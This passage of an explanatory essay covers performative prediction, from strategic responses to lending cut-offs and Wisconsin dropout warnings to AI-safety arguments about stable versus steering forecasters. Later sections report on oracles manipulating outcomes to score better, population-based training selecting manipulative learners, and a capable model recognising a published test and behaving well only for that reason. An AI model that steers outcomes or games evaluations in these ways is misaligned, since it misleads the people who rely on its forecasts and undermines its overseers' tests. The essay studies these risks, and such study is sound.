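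In a large population, these individual jumps partly average out. If original scores are spread evenly from 300 to 850, a cut-off of 620 leaves nobody between 600 and 620 and puts 3.6 percent of applicants at exactly 620. Raising the cut-off by one point moves most of that group up a point, while about 0.2 percent of applicants fall back about 20 points. Scores change by only about 0.07 points on average, so the distribution map still has low sensitivity.

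The spike at the cut-off also makes the loss jump if the lender measures loss as the share of wrong decisions. Moving the cut-off from 620 to 621 on the same data reverses the decision for everyone in the spike. The retraining theorem requires a smooth and strongly convex loss, so it does not apply.

### What perfect rationality implies for stable and optimal models

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) that learners should not model applicants as knowing the cut-off and responding to it perfectly. To illustrate their results, suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an applicant with an original score of x has an x percent chance of repaying. Raising the score does not change that chance. The lender wants to accept people who are more likely than not to repay, so the best cut-off would be 50 if nobody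 raised their score.

If every applicant will pay to raise their score by up to 20 points, every cut-off from 60 to 70 is stable. With a cut-off of 65, for instance, applicants with original scores between 45 and 65 all end up at 65. On average, 55 percent of them repay, so the lender should accept them. Lowering the cut-off within that range would change nothing, because nobody's score remains between 45 and 65. Lowering it below 45 would admit people who would mostly default.

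If one applicant in ten never changes their score, there is no longer a stable cut-off. Some people now remain in the range that was empty, and those between 50 and 65 are more likely than not to repay. The lender can accept them by lowering the cut-off to 50. But then applicants with original scores from 30 to 50 move up to 50, and only 40 percent of them repay, so the lender raises the cut-off to 51 to keep them out. Those applicants then move up to 51. If cut-offs are whole numbers, retraining raises the cut-off one point at a time to 60, then lowers it to 50, and the cycle repeats.

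Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that in settings like this, if even a small fraction of applicants, chosen at random, never responds and the rest respond perfectly, no stable cut-off exists. A stable cut-off exists only if everyone responds or nobody does.

If everyone responds, the lender's optimal cut-off is 70. Applicants with original scores of at least 50 will reach it, and the rest will not, so the lender's decisions are as accurate as if nobody had changed their score. But a higher cut-off is harder for applicants to reach. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure this effect by the social burden, the average cost of reaching the cut-off for people who deserve acceptance. Applicants who would repay need 4.2 extra points on average at a cut-off of 50, 7.2 at 60 and 11.4 at 70. Gaining 11.4 points costs more than half of what the loan is worth to them.

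The optimal cut-off is lower if fewer people respond. It is 68 if one in ten people never responds, and 60 if half never do. If nobody responds, a lender that sets the cut-off at 70 rejects everyone who scores between 50 and 70, although 60 percent of them would repay. This raises its error rate from 25 to 29 percent.

Jagadeesan and colleagues proved a general version of this pattern for cut-offs on a single score. They compared all responses in which nobody puts in more effort than acceptance is worth and lowering the cut-off never causes anyone to be rejected. Under mild assumptions, perfect rationality gives the highest optimal cut-off, and so the greatest burden. Perfectly rational applicants cross the cut-off whenever acceptance is worth the effort, so the lender has to set it higher to keep out the less reliable ones.

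They conclude that when several accounts of behaviour are plausible, a lender should not choose the one that burdens applicants most. This moral argument does not settle which account is true.

### Noisy responses

The evidence they cite on that question is mostly the absence of spikes at cut-offs. In credit data from 2003, the distribution of scores looks continuous, although lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for their best rates. Yelp's rounding of restaurant ratings to the nearest half star gives restaurants a reason to post fake reviews, but the number of restaurants does not jump significantly at the rounding points. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did spike at the pass marks, because teachers adjusted them while grading. The spikes disappeared after the state reformed grading around 2012, although students still had a strong reason to aim for the pass mark.

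The spike remains even if some people find it harder to move than others, because the difficulty affects who moves but not where they stop. But a smooth distribution could also mean that hardly anyone responded, or that lenders used different cut-offs.

People clearly did respond in a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, which Jagadeesan and colleagues describe. Participants used an app that imitated digital lending and earned a reward if it classified them as having a high income. Those who saw the exact decision rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see the rule often moved in the wrong direction.

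Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore propose a noisy-response model, in which each person acts on the true cut-off plus a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. In the lending example, an applicant with a score of 605 who believes the cut-off is 615 spends $100 to reach 615, five points short of the true cut-off of 620. An applicant with a score of 615 who believes the cut-off is 612 does nothing. No applicant spends more than the $200 that acceptance is worth.

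The errors spread people out around the cut-off and remove the spike. Moving the cut-off by one point then changes at most 1/(2σ) of the distribution, or 5 percent if σ is 10 points. A small gradient step on the lender's loss therefore depends continuously on the cut-off, so by Brouwer's theorem the step leaves some cut-off unchanged. Such a cut-off is locally stable and exists even if some people never respond. In simulations with 100,000 people, retraining swung widely under perfect rationality once a small share did not respond, and noise greatly reduced the swings.

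Noise also lowers the optimal cut-off. Applicants who start below the cut-off now succeed only if they overestimate it, so at most half of them succeed. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, small errors lower the optimal cut-off from 70 to about 60 and the burden from 11.4 to 7.2 points. However, the burden includes only the cost of reaching the real cut-off, not the money people waste by aiming too low or too high.

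Researchers still usually assume that people respond to a model with perfect rationality. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) describes an idealized best response as typical. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) explains that best responses are discontinuous in all but the simplest cases, which has limited most research to linear classifiers. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) compares the theory with responses generated by language models, which cannot replace observations of people.

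### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

A prediction can also change outcomes because officials act on it, even if the person it concerns never sees it. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a yearly estimate of each middle school student's chance of graduating on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) analysed data on about 215,000 eighth-graders for whom they had both a prediction and an outcome.

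The system labels students as high risk if their estimated chance of graduating is below roughly 75.5 percent, low risk if it is above roughly 81.5 percent, and moderate risk if it is in between. The labels sort students well. The on-time graduation rate was 97 percent in the low-risk group, 83 percent in the moderate group, and under 70 percent in the high-risk group.

That comparison cannot show whether the labels changed anything, because the groups differed from the start. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Students within a percentage point of the cut-off are nearly alike apart from their label, so the label probably caused any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off.

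| Change of label | Students near the cut-off | Estimated change in graduation, in points | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |

Both estimates suggest that warnings help students graduate, as the state intended, and so make the prediction less accurate, but both intervals include zero. Farina and Perdomo cite Wisconsin as a case where graduation jumps at the cut-off, which the 2023 analysis cannot establish.

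A weak effect would not be surprising. About two thirds of districts logged in to see the scores in a typical year, and the estimates cover only those districts. The department advised schools to look first at students with the high-risk label, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department did not prescribe what schools should do for these students, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. The same label may have led to tutoring in one school and nothing in another.

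The scores were also badly calibrated, understating students' chances of graduating throughout. About 80 percent of White students with a score of about 35 percent graduated. The effect Kim and Perdomo worry about, in which successful help makes a prediction look wrong, probably explains little of this 45-point gap, since the estimated effect of a warning is about 5 percentage points.

Wisconsin's retraining also differs from the retraining in the theory. The state trained a new model every year, but it had to wait for students to finish school before it could train on their data. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used data on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Any change in how schools used the scores therefore took at least five years to reach the training data, and by then several newer models had replaced the one that caused the change.

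### Clicks on search results

People respond much more strongly to the order of search results. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this with a browser extension that rearranged result pages before the user saw them. For each new search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The 85 participants used Google and Bing as usual for up to five months, and the analysis covers 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google.

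Google's top result received 43 percent of clicks when it appeared in first place. Its share fell to 24 percent when the extension swapped it with the second result. When the extension swapped it with the third, its share fell by 27 points, a loss of more than half of its clicks. On searches with a shopping box, ranking a result one place lower and showing advertisements and boxes above it together reduced its clicks by 66 percent.

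The researchers designed the experiment with an antitrust case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The experiment's figures give a lower limit on Google's performative power over its users.

In every arrangement of Google's results tested, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked results by clicks would therefore tend to keep whichever result it had already put first, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call all of these rankings close to performatively stable. But the rankings are not equally good. Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than the usual second or third result did there, which suggests that it was more relevant. Swapping the results at random revealed this difference, which checking for stability would not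 do.

The experiment measures only immediate reactions. It cannot show how website owners would adapt or whether users would lose trust after months of poor rankings. The researchers assume that the order of results on one page does not affect later searches. They also recruited the participants personally, so the participants' habits may not be typical. However, the Commission reported a similar loss of clicks in the United Kingdom for results that moved down two places.

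### Learning the response from recorded predictions

Most learners cannot freely vary their predictions, but they may have years of records. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) ask when such records are enough to learn how people respond to predictions. They assume outcome performativity, which means that a prediction ŷ can change a person's outcome y but not their features x. The learner fits an ordinary model that predicts y from x and ŷ, then uses it to estimate what y would be under a different ŷ.

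A deployed model's records are generally not enough to determine how its predictions affect outcomes, because most models always give the same prediction for the same features. Suppose the true outcome is 2x + ½ŷ and the deployed model predicts ŷ = x. The recorded outcomes are then 2.5x, just as they would be if the true outcome were 2.5x and predictions had no effect.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records are enough:

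- The predictions were partly random, for instance because the learner added noise to protect privacy. People with the same features then got different predictions, and the learner can compare their outcomes. This works for any new model whose predictions had some chance of occurring under the old one.
- The deployed model was more complicated than the direct effect of the features. If it predicted ŷ = x + x² in the example, the outcomes would be 2.5x + ½x². A learner that knows the direct effect of x to be a straight line can attribute the curve to the predictions and recover their effect of ½.
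- The predictions were labels, such as high or moderate risk, and the features affect outcomes without jumps. The learner can then measure the effect at the cut-off, as in Wisconsin.

The last two methods also require that the effects of features and predictions are additive. Otherwise, a comparison at the cut-off applies only to people near it. If the direct effect of x is nonlinear, the second method will wrongly count part of that nonlinearity as an effect of the predictions.

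Random predictions need the fewest assumptions, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues doubt that regulators would let lenders assign interest rates at random. The Mexican bank in the credit card trial did assign rates at random, so the practice is possible in at least some places.

Researchers tested the approach on census records with simulated responses. Including the recorded predictions produced models that stayed accurate after a new predictor replaced the old one when one of the three conditions held, but made accuracy worse when none did. The Wisconsin researchers ran a related test on real data, adding the state's scores to everything else they knew about each student, and still could not rule out that the scores had no effect.

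All of this assumes that features stay fixed. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose a test of whether predictions change which cases turn up. For some cases, the test ignores the usual model. It divides a feature into ranges, predicts "yes" in some and "no" in others, and regularly reverses the pattern. If cases become more common in a range whenever its prediction is "yes", the predictions are probably the cause, since outside events would not follow the reversals. In simulations the test usually detected strong feedback and raised false alarms at most 20 percent of the time. Using it on loan applicants would mean giving some of them arbitrary decisions. Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no data set in which anyone had detected this kind of drift.

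### Which assumptions hold up

The evidence fits a smooth overall response better than it fits perfect rationality. Where people control their own features, their errors seem to make the response near the cut-off more gradual. Total clicks across all searches may also change gradually when a ranking model changes. A tiny change to the model can swap two nearly tied results and move many clicks on that search, but few pairs are that close. It is less clear whether outcomes jump when officials act on a cut-off, and the Wisconsin data are too noisy to tell.

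A weak response is plausible for lending and for Wisconsin's warnings, but not for search rankings. Even in the first two cases, nobody can yet check whether ρ is below 1, the condition required for retraining. Sensitivity is defined in terms of changes in a model's parameters, while the field studies measured the effect of a new interest rate, label or position on a page. To convert those effects into a sensitivity, a learner would have to know how its parameters determine these decisions and how much both the features and the outcomes change.

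The assumption that data reflect only the current model has the least support. In Wisconsin, the training data were years older than the model in use, and the search experiment was not designed to detect delayed effects. With a lag like Wisconsin's, a learner could retrain every year and never fit a model to the data that its latest model produced.

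## Whether a stable predictor steers people less

The safety argument for stable predictors rests on their incentives, but a predictor with no incentive to cause a bank run can still cause one. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a published forecast p leads to a run with probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 percent. The calculations that follow are the author's own.

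### Calm or panic

Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks, and each new forecast equals the rate of runs that followed the previous one. This is retraining, so the forecast after p is f(p). If the first forecast is 50 percent, the next is

f(0.5) = 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.4 × (−0.1) × (−0.4) = 0.476.

Retraining then gives 44.6, 41.0 and 36.7 percent, and reaches 10.7 percent in the eleventh round. Retraining from a first forecast of 70 percent gives 71.8, 73.8 and 75.9 percent, and reaches 88.6 percent in the eleventh round. The fixed point at 60 percent separates the two cases. The slope of f there is 1.225, so each round increases a small distance from 60 percent by more than a fifth. The slopes at 10 and 90 percent are 0.4 and 0.64, both below 1, so retraining settles at those values.

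The expected squared error of a forecast p is

p² + (1 − 2p)f(p).

The error is lowest at 100 percent, where it equals 1 − f(1) = 0.054. It has another low point at about 3.1 percent and a peak at about 51.6 percent, so a system that improves its score only in small steps may never reach 100 percent, depending on which side of the peak it starts.

| Forecaster | First forecast | Final forecast | Chance of a run | Expected squared error |
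|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains | Below 60% | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Retrains | Above 60% | 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| Improves its score in small steps | Below 51.6% | 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| Improves its score in small steps | Above 51.6% | 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |
| Compares all forecasts and takes the best | Any | 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

If the first forecast is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, the average chance of a run is 42 percent with retraining, 50 percent with small steps and 95 percent for the forecaster that compares everything. Stability therefore removes the pull toward a run, but a run can still happen. Retraining is only modestly safer than small steps, and a steering forecaster that starts from a low forecast causes slightly fewer runs than a stable one. Retraining is much safer only when compared with a system that can find the best score anywhere, which is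 the kind that worries safety researchers most.

### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

A stable forecast can seriously harm people even when it is the only stable one. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then reserves the therapy for patients with the best predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

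Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and that 60 percent of them survive six months with or without therapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 percent survive with therapy and 20 percent without. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model forecasts 60 percent survival for slow-growing tumours and 40 percent for fast-growing ones. If the hospital now treats only patients with a forecast above 50 percent, survival among those with fast-growing tumours falls from 40 to 20 percent. Retraining lowers their forecast to 20 percent, which changes no decisions, so the model is now stable and its forecasts are exactly right.

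The usual checks would not reveal the harm. Hospitals often judge such a model by how well it ranks patients. The score is the chance that a random survivor had a higher forecast than a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. In this example, it rises from 0.60 to 0.71 after deployment. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could keep their score or improve it, sometimes by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects. Their theory covers a simple setting with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

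Defenders of stability can answer that the hospital's rule caused the harm. A separate forecast for each treatment would have shown that therapy doubles survival for fast-growing tumours. Treutlein and Hudson would also ask only questions that have a single, safe fixed point. But somebody then has to judge which fixed points are safe, and a forecast's accuracy doesn't help with that judgment.

The same two researchers, writing as Rubi and Johannes, make the more hopeful conjecture that fixed points tend to look good to the people who hear the forecast. They reason that a forecast influences events through the people who act on it, and that people will not knowingly act in a way the forecast shows to be bad for them. They acknowledge an exception for actions that make sense for each person but hurt everyone together, such as selling shares because a forecast predicts a falling market. A bank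 run is another example, because each depositor is right to withdraw if the others will.

Bengio and colleagues add a separate check before publication. Their software estimates how much an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. If a bank run had a 10 percent chance without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 90 percent would multiply the odds by 81, while publishing one of 10 percent would leave them unchanged. The check would block the first forecast and allow the second, provided that its designers had listed bank runs as a harm and the predictor estimated the risk well.

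### The search for a fixed point

Treutlein and Hudson warn that an oracle with a stop-gradient may end up optimizing outcomes in order to find a fixed point. A system might try out candidate answers on its model of the world until it finds one that would come true if given. If few answers would, the search may favour answers that people follow closely, since those are the ones that come true. Retraining also selects among fixed points. In the bank example, it never settles at 60 percent, although that forecast is as accurate as the other two.

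The starting point decides between 10 and 90 percent here, so this selection is different from steering for a better score. If the system instead chose the fixed point with the best score, it would have a systematic preference. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with two outcomes, the best-scoring fixed point is always the lowest or the highest one. In the bank example, the two tie under squared error. The exponential scoring rules that make optimal reports more accurate would break the tie in favor of 90 percent, because they give an accurate forecast a better score the higher its probability is. A designer could reverse the preference by asking for the probability of no run, but would first have to decide which outcome is better.

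Bengio and colleagues would write that decision into the auditable rules of their selection software. In the bank example, a rule that picks the fixed point with fewer runs would always publish a prediction of 10 percent, which would lower the average chance of a run from 42 to 10 percent. Most of the achievable reduction in risk therefore comes from deliberately choosing the right fixed point.

### Keeping the forecaster with the best record

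Choosing among trained systems can bring steering back, as Treutlein and Hudson warned. Suppose a developer trains several forecasters for the bank, and most end up announcing 10 or 90 percent, but one announces 100 percent because of a flaw in its training. The flawed forecaster has the lowest expected error, so a developer who keeps the forecaster with the best record will tend to keep the flawed one.

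*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this effect in simple tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the honest prediction is zero for each. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. When both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions give an expected squared error of 2 per round, while predicting just above 0.5 for one number and zero for the other reduces it to about 1.25. Ordinary gradient training did not produce this manipulation.

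The researchers then used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly changes their training settings. The performance measure was unchanged, but large populations often learned the manipulation, and more frequent replacement made this more common.

A second test showed that a learner can pick up this behaviour without any selection. In each round, the learner chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating costs half a point now and earns one point in the next round, but the learner is meant to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should never cooperate. A version of Q-learning nevertheless cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last choice, the rewards it received when cooperating were mostly half a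 point higher than those it received when defecting. It therefore attributed the benefit of its previous choice to the current one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change only above 60 percent accuracy, which suggests that stronger systems find ways to change their users more easily. The researchers built users' susceptibility into the simulation, so the results are little evidence of how large the effect would be on a real platform.

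One remedy is to move learners between copies of the environment, so that the next learner gets the benefit of any manipulation. This almost eliminated the problem in the two simple tests, apart from some runs with small populations, but it did not work in the recommender simulation. Bengio and colleagues instead ban choosing between versions by their results after deployment, though those results may still enter the data for a later training run. A developer can follow this rule internally, but customers may still prefer the company whose forecaster has the best record.

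### Aims that training did not reward

Treutlein and Hudson note that a system rewarded only for accuracy in training may still pursue some other objective when it makes new predictions. Training on past events cannot rule this out, because honest and manipulative oracles score equally well on those events. In an essay signed Rubi and Johannes, they concluded that an oracle ignoring all effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety, but that it is unlikely to arise by default and nobody knew how to train for it.

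Some of the aims that fit past data equally well cover more than one question. An oracle that minimized its total error over time could lower that total by discouraging people from asking anything else. One that maximized its number of correct answers could get more of them right if people asked many easy questions in quick succession. Either might answer the current question less accurately to influence what people ask next.

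If training favours simpler solutions, however, it should favour honest reporting. To choose the report with the highest expected score, a system has to estimate the probabilities and then do further calculations with them. Those calculations never improve its score on past data, because honest reports already do best there. Rubi and Johannes consider this some reason for optimism, but not a guarantee.

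Bengio and colleagues try to turn a similar intuition into a bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors or very large ones. The argument for a modest C is that training does not reward predictors for the consequences of their predictions. Both arguments are theoretical, and the theorem does not cover harms that a single ordinary mistake could cause. For example, one badly wrong forecast might cause serious harm in a fragile banking system.

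### When influence is the purpose

Many predictions are meant to change what happens, so steering is not always something to avoid. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, which works best when its warnings turn out to be wrong because the driver brakes.

A predictor that avoids steering people can miss chances to help them. Suppose half of a group of pupils would drop out without help, and their school gives more tutoring to pupils with a higher forecast risk. The tutoring lowers the dropout rate by half a percentage point for each point of forecast risk, so a forecast of q percent leads to a dropout rate of 50 − q/2 percent. A model trained on records from before the tutoring forecasts 50 percent, and 25 percent drop out. Retraining then cuts the forecast to 25 percent, which reduces the tutoring and raises the dropout rate to 37.5 percent. With further retraining,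 the forecast settles at 33⅓ percent, which matches the resulting dropout rate. Retraining has made the forecast accurate, but it has also raised the dropout rate from 25 percent to 33⅓ percent.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions. If its forecasts match the outcomes in both periods, the outcomes must be the same, so the decisions based on the model changed nothing. A model can therefore lose accuracy after deployment because the decisions based on it improved outcomes.

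Whether steering is good or bad thus depends on whose loss the learner minimizes. Squared error measures the forecaster's mistakes, while depositors care about runs and pupils care about graduating. In the bank example, a forecaster that minimized the chance of a run would announce about 0.7 percent, and the actual chance would then be 8.1 percent. This false forecast would prevent about two more runs in a hundred than an honest forecast of 10 percent. Publishing 10 percent instead of 90 percent prevents eighty in a hundred. In this example, people can therefore get nearly all the benefit of well-meant steering without giving up accuracy.

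Better still, the school can decide on tutoring directly instead of tying it to a forecast of what will happen. To do this, it needs a forecast for each possible response, such as an omnipredictor provides. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* illustrates the idea with Covid-19. If officials impose distancing whenever a forecast predicts that many infections are more likely than not, and distancing prevents them, no single forecast can be correct. A pair of forecasts that predicts many infections without distancing and few with it remains correct whatever officials do. This requires that the forecasts affect infections only through the officials' decision.

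The forecaster still needs a reason to report both numbers honestly. One solution in the same paper is to reward it for good outcomes for the decision-maker, plus a suitably scaled reward for accuracy. This aligns its interests with those of the people who use the forecast, but it also gives the forecaster a stake in what happens, which the safety argument was meant to avoid. Rubi and Johannes object that getting an oracle to use its influence for good is the same problem as aligning an AI that acts on its own. The approach works better for a school whose aims are easy to write down than for a very capable system whose users can't specify everything they care about.

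### Other ways to limit influence

Three rival proposals try to weaken the influence itself or the reward for using it:

- People could ask only about things that a forecast cannot affect, as Treutlein and Hudson advise, though this excludes many questions that matter for decisions.
- An oracle could forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer, and developers could train it only on a small random share of answers that they keep hidden until the outcome is known.
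- Forecasters could compete, either in pairs that earn points only by beating each other, as in Hudson's simulation, or in a prediction market where no trader is large enough to gain by moving the outcome.

The last two can still lead to harmful fixed points. Rubi and Johannes point out that if two companies each have an oracle that ignores its own influence, each oracle will still account for the effect of the other's published forecast. The two forecasts can then agree only at a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the price in a market of small traders settles close to a fixed point, which could be 90 percent in the bank example.

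### Evidence from trained forecasters

There is little evidence from 2025 or 2026 on whether trained predictors or language models behave like stable forecasters or like ones that optimize their influence. Work on forecasting with language models mostly uses events that are already over, which avoids the question. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), for example, a model made several forecasts for each of many resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using only information from before a cut-off date, and then learned from the outcomes. Its accuracy improved, but its forecasts could not have changed the outcomes, so the results are consistent with both kinds of forecaster.

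*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, an online proposal, suggests giving language models the tests of Krueger and colleagues. It predicts that ordinary pretraining on text will produce models that ignore the consequences of their predictions, but it reports no results. Researchers could also test a model directly by giving it the formula from the bank example and asking for a forecast to publish. A stable forecaster would answer 10, 60 or 90 percent, while one that maximized accuracy, as measured by squared error, would answer 100 percent.

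The answer might be hard to interpret, because a language model can imitate a scheming forecaster from its training text without having that aim, and the question's wording may affect its answer. The proposal's preferred method is therefore to train the model briefly inside the test, rewarding it only for the present step. If the model still gave up present reward for later gains, that would be stronger evidence of steering. Passing would be less informative, since a capable model might recognize a published test and behave well for that reason.
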